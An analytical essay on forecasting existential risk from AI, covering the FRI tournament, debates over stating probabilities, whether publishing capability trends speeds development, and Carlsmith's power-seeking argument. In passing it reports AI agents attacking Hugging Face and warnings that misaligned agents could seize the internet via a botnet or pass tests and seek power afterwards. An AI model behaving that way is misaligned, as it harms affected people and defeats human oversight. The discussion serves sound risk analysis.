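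The way FRI asked the question may matter even more than whom it asked. In a survey of the public, FRI had some people give their estimates as percentages and others as odds, such as one in a thousand, and the odds were about a million times lower. A reader of FRI's announcement wondered whether the experts' 3% was partly a result of the question being in percentages. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but thought it would be smaller among people who already had views on the subject or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

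FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

Estimates also vary between groups of forecasters. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the risk of global catastrophe at 30% on a question much like FRI's, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. According to Astral Codex Ten, their estimate of catastrophe from AI then rose from 6% to 15% in about a year. Scott Alexander suggested that Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and after reading the tournament's results he lowered it to 20–25%, which was as low as he could honestly go.

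Reciprocal scores may not show which participants to believe. People with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, but this was only five people. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have talked to one another a lot, so their scores may reflect familiarity more than insight.

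Some of the tournament's other results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold, so an uncertain probability doesn't always make the decision uncertain. (When FRI asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear risk.) But allocating a hypothetical $10,000 is much easier than restricting what a company may build, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with restrictions of that kind.

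Part of the disagreement also seems to be about timing. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the AI experts at 2%, a ninefold difference. Under that assumption, they gave 1% and 6%. When FRI also extended the deadline to 2200, they gave 3% and 7%, little more than a twofold difference. The comparison is rough, because the later question asked about human extinction without specifying the cause. It still suggests that better forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which trend trackers can produce, would remove some of the disagreement.

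### Forecasts that people can check

Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to use some forecasts. They think forecasters can usefully predict milestones, such as when AI will reach a given score on a test or how much it will affect employment. These events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record, and planning for lost jobs needs less justification than restricting a technology.

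Narayanan and Kapoor object when forecasters define the milestone badly. Their example is a Metaculus question on whether there will be "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which Metaculus defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 people had answered it, with a combined forecast of 96%. Taken at face value, this would make the transition to AGI an urgent concern for every government. They agreed with the 96% on Metaculus's definition but thought it meant very little, since AI that passes exams may still be unable to do most people's jobs.

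Forecasters need a definition of AGI that everyone can check, but such definitions tend to be narrow. One question in FRI's tournament instead counts AGI as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom says it has. This avoids treating an exam result as proof of AGI but makes the outcome depend on one man's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasts of direct effects, such as military spending on AI or changes in how people do their jobs, though they concede that these are harder to define and measure.

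By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the result that language models achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and experts had given it 21.4%. For the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the probabilities were 7.2% and 25%. For QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, they were 20.1% and 43.5%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

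Forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about $4 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

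Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. FRI adds that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. AI has been changing quickly, so these results may say less about how well published trends can forecast it.

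FRI then compared each person's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk, including extinction, and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, made the year before, that a track record can't show whom to believe about existential risk. However, a modest relationship could easily go undetected with 38 questions on subjects from benchmarks to bioweapons, and many more questions will resolve in 2030.

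The rest of the follow-up's results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. They had said that anyone who paid attention to the tournament's risk estimates should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, because training in forecasting usually beats knowledge of a subject. But the superforecasters did much worse than the experts on the AI questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had also doubted that combining forecasts would help. It did, though averaging could not remove an error that nearly all the forecasters shared. The least accurate forecasts were of AI milestones, the kind they think governments can use.

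Narayanan and Kapoor also listed reasons to think that forecasters exaggerate the risk from AI, but the errors FRI could measure were underestimates of how fast AI would improve. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI improves and still overestimate how dangerous it will be. But most scenarios of AI catastrophe require very capable AI, so forecasters who should now expect it sooner have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk by 2100, unless they've also become more confident that people can control it.

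The Forecasting Research Institute can check a more important milestone in 2030, when it learns whether Bostrom thinks AGI has arrived. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Given the first results, officials who use milestone forecasts would do well to allow for AI reaching a milestone earlier than the median forecast, at least on benchmarks.

### Why state a number at all

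Molly Hickman, who analysed data for the tournament at FRI and later joined Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor soon after they published. She argued that people who refuse to give probabilities make forecasts anyway, in vaguer language. NATO officers gave widely varying answers when asked what percentages they attached to phrases such as "probably" and "little chance". Narayanan and Kapoor write about policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

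Narayanan and Kapoor do use numbers themselves when they want to be clear. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%. They tell the story to show how differently people interpret the same number, but it also shows how quickly stating a number can reveal a disagreement that the word "optimist" had hidden.

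Hickman thinks changes in a forecast can be more informative than its level. She imagines one person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both learn that an AI-enabled cyberattack has shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only from 10% to 10.2%. Comparing the two shows that they had different expectations about the next few years as well as about existential risk.

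The first person's figures are inconsistent, though. A 1% chance of the attack and a one in a thousand chance that it leads to catastrophe give a probability of one in 100,000 for this route alone, which is ten times their original estimate for all routes combined. A reader could find this mistake only because Hickman used numbers, which is a good argument for using them. But she works with probabilities professionally, so her mistake also makes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that hardly anyone handles very small probabilities well more plausible.

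Her best real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question on it on 11 December 2021. The forecast was 34% four days later, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February, so someone who followed the forecast would have had a useful warning. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this example, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times and the question had an answer within months.

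Karger's case for stating probabilities is more modest. In the interview, he said that people in congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. A published estimate gives them something to disagree with, even if it is wrong. He compared this to surveys of economists' inflation expectations, which help people track changes in opinion. However, economists can check those expectations against monthly inflation figures, and no one will ever be able to correct a survey of extinction risk that way.

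Karger also agreed with much of the critics' argument. He said policymakers can't easily rely on an unexplained number from people recruited online, and would sooner trust analysts who describe the mechanisms behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor praised the tournament for publishing its methods and reasoning at length, and they don't want forecasters to stop publishing. They are most critical of surveys that collect researchers' opinions and report the average, such as the one AI Impacts runs, and think policymakers should ignore such surveys.

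### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate existential risk from AI, but also that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. A reader of their essay asked whether the same uncertainty applies to the second claim. If the first claim is true, it is hard to see how they can be confident of the second. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought governments should also check that those policies would be enough if the risk is high.

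Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay. On the general point, they reply that people who want the government to limit others' freedom must justify the probabilities they rely on, while people who oppose the limits needn't justify theirs. This is a principle about how governments should treat citizens, so evidence can't show that it is wrong. But companies that build a dangerous system also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and someone who thinks the danger is serious could argue that the burden of proof falls on the companies.

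Their advice to prefer policies that suit a range of estimates is sensible, but it still requires somebody to choose the range. Let p be the risk, r the share of the risk that a policy would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens and c the cost of the policy. The policy is worth having if

p > c / (r × L)

A government can ignore much of the disagreement over probabilities when a measure is cheap, but not when it is expensive. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction and cost one ten-thousandth of what extinction would destroy. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the risk is above 0.1%, so it is justified at both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' median of 3%, but not at 0.015%. If it cost 50 times as much, it would be justified only above 5%, which is higher than both medians but lower than the 12% or more given by a quarter of AI experts.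 These costs are invented, and the example leaves open how to value future generations.

The formula also needs r, which is missing from every p(doom). Another reader pointed out that a probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much any policy would change it. For asteroids, people can estimate the danger if nobody acts, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. For AI, it is hard to define doing nothing, because companies make their products more controllable in the ordinary course of business. A forecaster might also give a low probability because they expect governments to act, so an official who took that number as a reason not to act would be misreading it.

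### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately instead of including it in a single probability. Andrew Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses methods from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics.

Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side of the six definitely has a star, so their Belief that the next roll will be a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. Only two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The two figures differ by 3/6 because three sides are unseen. Someone going only by the sides they had seen might instead put the chance of a star at 1/3.

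An expert on AI risk could answer in the same way, with three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty that catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Experts with very different opinions can give the same probability. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The first claims to know a lot and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second has hardly any evidence either way and finds catastrophe almost entirely plausible. Lohn shows that even two groups whose probabilities differ 250-fold, like those in FRI's later project on AI risk, could have equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

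The methods can also combine experts. Take one who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain, and suppose both are certain of the opposite for the rest. Their numbers, in the order C, N, I, are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The calculation goes as follows:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

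Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

These results change a great deal if the analyst makes different assumptions about what the experts meant:

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
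|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remaining 85% and 80% are certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |

The same two statements can produce a Plausibility of 4% or 100%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange results, and he would ask experts to estimate their own ignorance so that analysts don't have to guess it. That would solve part of the problem, but the experts would still be guessing.

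The 4.2% also looks odd because it is much lower than either expert's own figure. Dempster's rule treats the experts' opinions as independent evidence. When the experts assign no weight to ignorance, it also in effect assumes a starting probability of 50%, so an opinion of 15% or 20% counts as evidence against catastrophe. If the starting probability were 1%, the same opinions would be evidence for catastrophe, and combining them by ordinary probability theory would give about 81%. Real AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so their opinions are not independent. For them Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which produces something close to an average.

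Lohn agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that ignorance dominates and that a single probability conceals it, but they might not like the implications of his diagnosis. If nobody knows much, the Plausibility of catastrophe is high, and Lohn notes that alarmingly large figures could encourage governments to act more aggressively. The range may also leave an official unsure what to do. A Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32 give a clear enough answer if a policy is worth having only above 50%, or at anything above 1%, but not if the threshold is 10%.

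Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe, and also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. FRI could put both evidence questions to its expert panel without changing anything else.

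## The case that publishing capability trends raises the risk

Some people who take existential risk seriously worry that publishing data on AI capabilities speeds up the development that the trackers are warning about. They think AI companies and their investors get more use out of the data than the public does. They worry more about these data than about probabilities of extinction, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore those probabilities but are comfortable with forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do.

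Lennart Finke, a statistics student at ETH Zurich who used to research AI evaluations, made this case against METR's time-horizon graph on 24 June 2026 in *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (Finke, 2026). He contributed a task to METR's test suite, and writes that he is now less proud of that work. He asks whose decisions the graph informs. When AI automates labour, he argues, AI companies, their investors and their suppliers collect the gains, while everyone else bears the existential risk and loses jobs, so information that mainly helps the companies' side makes things worse. He thinks the public learns little from the graph, because many people use AI every day and already have a fair idea of what it can do, though their idea may be six months out of date.

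Investors also use AI every day, so this last point applies to them too. The graph shows the rate of improvement, which neither group can learn from using a chatbot. Finke's argument works better as a claim about who can act on the information sooner. An investor can move money within weeks, while voters have to wait for an election and then for a law.

Claybrough had already accused Epoch of much the same thing in early 2025. He wrote that Epoch tells investors and policymakers how much money is at stake in AI and which bottlenecks to work around, and builds benchmarks that developers can optimise for. He also said explicitly what Finke only assumes, that nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe. If so, faster progress leaves less time to find out. Someone who thinks companies will solve the problem as they go could agree that Epoch speeds up AI without objecting to it.

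Trend data could speed up AI development by attracting investment, by giving developers a target to train towards, or by setting a pace that companies feel they have to keep. The evidence for each of these effects is quite different.

### Whether the graph attracts investment

Finke's strongest evidence is *2026*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in January 2026. In it, the partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang call the performance of long-horizon agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and credit METR with tracking it. They estimate that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes. Assuming this doubles every seven months, they project that agents will manage a full working day in 2028, after four doublings, or 28 months. They also project a year of work by 2034 and a century by 2037, and advise founders to plan accordingly.

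Finke also mentions an article in The Atlantic that uses the graph as evidence against an AI bubble, and a November 2025 post in which roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, called the graph "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". *How to game the METR plot*, an essay narrated that December on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025), also suggests that the graph may have influenced significant investment. But its only evidence is anecdotes, including roon's post, which was probably half a joke, so the two critics are partly relying on the same source.

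Sequoia's essay shows that investors cite METR, but not that they would have invested less without it. Grady and Huang give METR one paragraph and put more weight on Claude Code and other coding agents, which they thought had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks. Sequoia had already invested in several of the start-ups they list as examples, so METR's graph may have helped them promote investments made for other reasons.

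They also have much better sources than a public graph. They thank Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Noam Brown of OpenAI for reviewing drafts of the essay. In April, the firm hosted more than 150 founders and researchers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* describes how Sequoia passed on the chip start-up Etched in 2023, then eagerly sought a place in a much later funding round. METR published its graph in between, but Sequoia also changed its leaders, AI improved a great deal, and Etched grew from three students in a dormitory into an established company. The graph's effect can't be separated from the effects of those other changes.

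The largest commitments don't fit the timing well either. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, in January 2025, before METR's graph came out on 19 March.

Still, a small effect on a very large flow of money might matter, and it is possible to get a rough idea of how much. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, and the graph persuades investors to pay for a fraction x more of it than they otherwise would, permanently. Developers then reach any given level of compute earlier by

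time gained = log(1 + x) / log(4) years

If the graph raises investment by 1%, developers gain less than three days. They gain 25 days if it raises investment by 10%, and six months only if it doubles investment. The estimate assumes that developers are limited by money, though they are often short of chips and electricity instead. It also leaves out any effect on the growth rate, which would add up over time. If 10% is plausible, the harm would be a few weeks, which governments may or may not have made up for through their use of the same data.

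### Whether benchmarks become targets

Public tests have influenced the direction of AI research before. In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, a contest in recognising what photographs show, with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. The contest gave researchers a score that everyone accepted and a large set of labelled photographs to train on.

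METR's tests could have a similar effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of its tasks, and that only six of them were in the two-to-four-hour range when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, so a developer who wanted a longer time horizon could train on such contests.

A developer who did this would mostly mislead people, because the model would look more capable than it was. The model would be better at hacking, which is dangerous in itself, but general-purpose AI would be no closer. The acceleration argument requires developers to improve the underlying ability because doing so raises a public score. Finke thinks companies do try to place higher on METR's graph and that this contributes noticeably to short-term progress, but he gives no evidence and says his wider argument doesn't depend on it.

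The argument is rather weak for METR's graph. Customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks, so companies would be working on them whether or not anyone measured this ability. The argument is more convincing for abilities with few customers. FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, tests a skill that hardly any business needs, so the benchmark may be a large part of the reason to pursue it.

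Sevilla accepts some acceleration of AI as a downside of Epoch's mission. He gave Claybrough two examples of work that plausibly contributes to it, FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training (training one model across several data centres). The paper is closer to engineering advice than to a trend line, and a developer without enough electricity at any one site could use it directly.

### Whether a trend becomes a schedule

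Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 revised this to every two years. The industry followed "Moore's law" for decades. METR and many journalists have compared the time-horizon trend to it, and Finke thinks the comparison is more accurate than they realise. Moore, who had co-founded a chip company, was describing his law by 2000 as "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than the trend, so they all invested enough to keep up. Carver Mead, who coined the phrase "Moore's law", said in 1992 that it was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe".

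Finke concludes that METR's graph also helps to cause the progress it predicts. A commenter on LessWrong replied that AI's scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute, don't depend on what anyone wants and so are more like physics than like Moore's law. But even if a scaling law determines how well a model performs with a given amount of compute, people still decide how fast to buy that compute, and a published trend could affect their decision.

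The commenter also correctly pointed out that a graph from March 2025 can't explain earlier progress. This matters because progress seemed to be accelerating already. METR's original paper noted that progress in 2024 looked faster than its seven-month doubling trend. It put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Between those two releases, the time horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months.

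If companies had treated seven months as the pace to keep, they would have had no reason to go twice as fast. Moore did say "at least as fast", so a published trend could act as a minimum, but a minimum that every company comfortably exceeds puts little pressure on any of them.

Chip makers also needed a shared schedule more than AI companies do. Each generation of chips took years to develop and depended on separate suppliers having new machines and materials ready at the same time, so the industry eventually published joint roadmaps. AI companies release models every few months and can test a rival's model the day it comes out. They also had their own trend lines before METR did. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, commented that this stretched the idea of scaling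 laws, much as the chip industry had reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold.

Rivalry between AI companies explains the pace of development well enough without published capability trends. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would each like more time but are afraid to slow down alone. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence, meant to set a good example, also makes other companies race.

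### Who learns something new

Trackers answer these concerns by saying that companies already know how fast their own models are improving, so publication mostly informs outsiders. When Epoch launched in 2022, a commenter on *Announcing Epoch* worried that its data would get people excited about building larger models, and noted that The Economist had shown Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". A member of Epoch's team replied that talking about scaling was unlikely to make big companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives.

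The same person said that Epoch had at least three times dropped a project or edited something out of an article because it might not want to call attention to the topic. So Epoch takes the objection seriously in particular cases. These decisions are defensible, though they slightly qualify Epoch's claim to study facts without an agenda.

The reply is a strong answer to the fear that METR's graph helps developers, since a company already knows its own progress. But it doesn't know what its rivals have yet to release, and METR's November report, even with its redactions, showed competitors how much Anthropic's research had sped up. A report like that can intensify a race in a way that tests of released models can't.

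The reply is weaker against the fear about investors, since investors are outsiders too. Governments are also outsiders, and Finke calls their use of the data the best counter-argument he can think of. He finds it plausible that governments are better aligned with their own citizens than companies are, but isn't sure they draw good conclusions from the evidence. He thinks the graph shifts power from the public to governments, investors and companies, which "might or might not be net-positive". Overall, he thinks the graph raises existential risk, though he is unsure of that too.

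### The calls for a slower pace

If trend data helped safety, one might expect people who want AI to slow down to cite it. Several calls for a slowdown appeared in the summer and autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

On 28 July, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The text appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and in the newsletter of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They argue that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The statement doesn't mention METR, Epoch or any other tracker, and it contains no trend figures.

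Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives little sign that he relied on trackers either. He writes that two things convinced him. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) identifies them as the attack on Hugging Face and the speed of progress since the middle of the year, which was partly due to AI helping to build AI. Amodei estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Infobae mentions METR as an example of an outside evaluator, not as a source of data. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the same two reasons and includes no tracker's figures.

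Sam Altman of OpenAI also started talking about pacing after the attack, which he called the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In a letter on 4 September, state lawmakers called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" and urged companies to coordinate (New York State Assembly, 2026).

This supports Finke's argument. The investors' essay cites METR by name, while the best-known calls for a slowdown appeal mainly to an incident and to what companies see internally. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because company employees and chief executives have the least need for public data. The lawmakers are a better test, and they based their argument on agents going rogue. Against Finke's argument, the AI Futures Project based *AI 2027* partly on METR's trend, and the scenario reached the vice president.

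People who want AI to advance more slowly may also need the trackers later. Infobae reports that Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and compared it to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Each side could count the other's silos from satellites. Enforcing a limit on AI would require a way to measure its speed that both governments trusted. A tracker that had stopped publishing general trends in 2026 would have little to offer them.

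### Finke's test for useful measurement

Finke admires most of METR's work and doesn't want it to close, but he asks evaluators to spend less of their effort on general capabilities. In his view, the better evaluations are "opinionated on how AI development should continue". His example is tests of monitorability, which measure how easily people can follow what an AI system is doing and catch misbehaviour. A developer can learn what to fix from a poor score on these tests, whereas a long time horizon shows only that the model is good.

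The test is a sensible way to choose between two new projects, but trackers would lose a lot if they applied it to everything. METR would lose the trends it uses to judge how long models will stay too weak to cause a catastrophe. When it assessed GPT-5.1, for example, it extrapolated time horizons six months ahead. Governments would lose the figures behind compute thresholds, and Kokotajlo would lose his means of telling whether a slowdown was working. Epoch could also lose the trust of sceptics if its work came with built-in recommendations.

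The test also sorts measurements less clearly than Finke suggests. Businesses will buy more agents if they can monitor them, so a monitorability score could also attract investment. METR could make the time-horizon graph opinionated without changing the data, by drawing a line across it and saying which safeguards a company should have before its models cross that line.

Trackers could instead limit who sees the riskier results. In a discussion of his work on detecting AI persuasion, Finke agreed that researchers should consider showing further improvements only to safety organisations. For general trends this would probably backfire, because an investor like Sequoia could still ask its contacts at the AI companies, while a legislator in a small country would have to rely on the companies' press releases.

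### What would settle it

Most of this dispute is about checkable facts. METR often publishes a model's time horizon days or weeks after the model's release, when markets have already reacted to the model itself. If chip makers' shares then tend to rise on a surprisingly high estimate and fall on a surprisingly low one, METR's graph is affecting investment. Researchers could also show investors the same pitch with and without the graph and compare how much they would invest. Investment memos from before and after March 2025 would be better evidence still, as would Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale. If the company quotes METR's figures there, it must think they help to sell shares.

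The most useful evidence about developers would be internal planning documents that set a target for METR's time horizon measure, or that show a team changing what it trains on after a benchmark came out. Outsiders could compare progress on public benchmarks with progress on private ones of similar difficulty. If scores rise only on the public tests, developers are gaming them. If the skills covered by public tests also improve faster than neighbouring skills on private tests, the benchmarks are probably steering real research. METR's researchers inside Anthropic might be able to find out, although they would be investigating the effects of METR's own graph.

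The lack of evidence counts more against the claimed benefits of publishing trends than against the claimed harms. Laws and testimony are public, so trackers can fairly be asked for examples of governments using trend data. Investors and developers make their decisions in private, so the kind of harm that Finke and Claybrough describe could be happening without leaving much evidence. But nothing Finke and Claybrough have produced so far suggests that it is large.

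## How far capability trends change estimates of existential risk

The case for publishing capability trends also depends on how much people can learn from them about existential risk. One way to find out is to break an argument for catastrophe into steps and see which ones the data affect. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written while Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, estimates how likely people are to lose control of power-seeking AI, and to suffer an existential catastrophe as a result, by 2070. Its argument is fairly easy to examine this way because it has six premises, each with its own probability.

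### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column is a rough judgement of how much trackers' work bears on each premise.

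| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | What trackers can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | A great deal, from compute, spending and capability tests |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Something, from sales and use of AI agents |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Little so far, mostly from tests of behaviour |
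| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Records of smaller incidents |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Something, from how fast capabilities are growing |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

If evidence removed all doubt that developers could build APS systems, that probability would rise from 65% to 100%, and the total would rise from about 5% to about 8%. If sales of AI agents also removed all doubt about the incentives, the total would be just under 10%. Chip counts and benchmark scores can't raise it much further, because the remaining probabilities depend on how AI systems behave and how people respond.

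In May 2022, Carlsmith reported that his estimate had risen above 10%. More confidence that APS systems were coming would not have raised it that far by itself, so he must have become more worried about at least one later step, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

The step from 5% to 8% is small because Carlsmith already thought APS systems fairly likely. Becoming certain of the first premise multiplies a person's total estimate by 1/P, where P is the probability they gave that premise before. The multiplier is about 1.5 for Carlsmith. It would be 20 for someone who gave APS systems only a 5% chance by 2070 but agreed with him on everything else, and their risk estimate would rise from 0.4% to 8%. Trend data should therefore matter most to people who doubt that powerful AI will arrive.

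Carlsmith was unsure of his estimates. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. So even complete certainty about the premise that trackers know most about would change his estimate by less than this variation in mood did.

Some measurable abilities matter for the later premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which works with claims close to Carlsmith's, includes the precondition that some AI systems know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Without this knowledge, a system could not easily behave well in tests and seek power afterwards. Evaluators can track this knowledge as they track other abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But a system that could deceive its testers might have no goal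 that gave it a reason to do so.

### From compute to a date

Carlsmith based his 65% estimate partly on forecasts. He used Metaculus's April 2021 forecast of a 54% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, on a question that Narayanan and Kapoor later criticised. He also used a survey of AI researchers, but advised against giving its numbers much weight because the answers changed so much with the wording. He also cited Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", whose model gave more than a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070.

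Cotra, who was also at Open Philanthropy, used compute trends to calculate directly when transformative AI might arrive. She first estimated how much compute developers would need to train it with 2020 methods, using biology as a guide. A low anchor was the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP, assuming about 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds (roughly 30 years). A very high anchor was the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on the compute needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain.

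She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required, and how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets would increase the compute developers could afford. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when developers can afford the required compute. Her median estimate for that date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved her personal median to around 2040.

A simplified version shows which inputs matter most:

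years to wait = log(R / C) / log(g)

R is the compute required with today's methods, C is the compute of the largest training run so far, and g is the annual growth in what that compute can achieve, including gains from better algorithms. If C starts at GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become twice as efficient each year, then g is 8. The wait is then about 5 years for an R of 10^30 FLOP, 11 years for 10^35, and 17 years for 10^41. If compute grew threefold instead, the 11 years would become 12 and a half.

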